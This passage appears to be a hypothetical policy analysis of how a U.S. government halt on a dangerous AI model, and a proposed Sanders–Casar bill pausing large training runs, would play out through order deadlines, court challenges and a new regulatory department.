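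If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, it could last until 15 April. The developer could ask for a hearing in the meantime but couldn't ask a court to judge the evidence. A final order issued on 15 April would run until 14 July, and the developer, or a customer that had lost access to the model, could challenge it as arbitrary in a Washington court. The Secretary would have to renew the order once to keep it in force until 1 September.

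Missing one deadline could end the halt for good, even if the model was as dangerous as before. If the final order lapsed on 14 July, the official couldn't simply issue another, because a final order is possible only while a provisional order is in force. He couldn't repeat the provisional order either, unless he had materially different facts. If he renewed the final order on time but let it lapse in the autumn, the developer could resume under the act's ordinary rules on reporting and audits, without having to pass the new safety test.

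If the Sanders and Casar bill had become law before the blackout, large training runs would already have stopped, and the President wouldn't need an order. If Congress passed it in response to the blackout, it would cover every developer above 10^25 operations at once. A company couldn't exempt itself by showing that its own model was safe. It could sue on constitutional grounds, but its case would probably be weak.

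The six-month period would have no effect under this bill, and the new department could take a long time to get ready. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and it issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. At that speed, a pause that began in March 2027 would last until about September 2029. Developers could ask a court to order the department to act faster, and safety campaigners might join them because they also want the rules.

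A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by declaring the department fully staffed while it was still small and having it issue weak rules. Campaigners would then have to persuade a judge that the department wasn't ready. The president could also leave the department empty, and the pause would legally remain in force, but only prosecutors who answer to him could enforce it.
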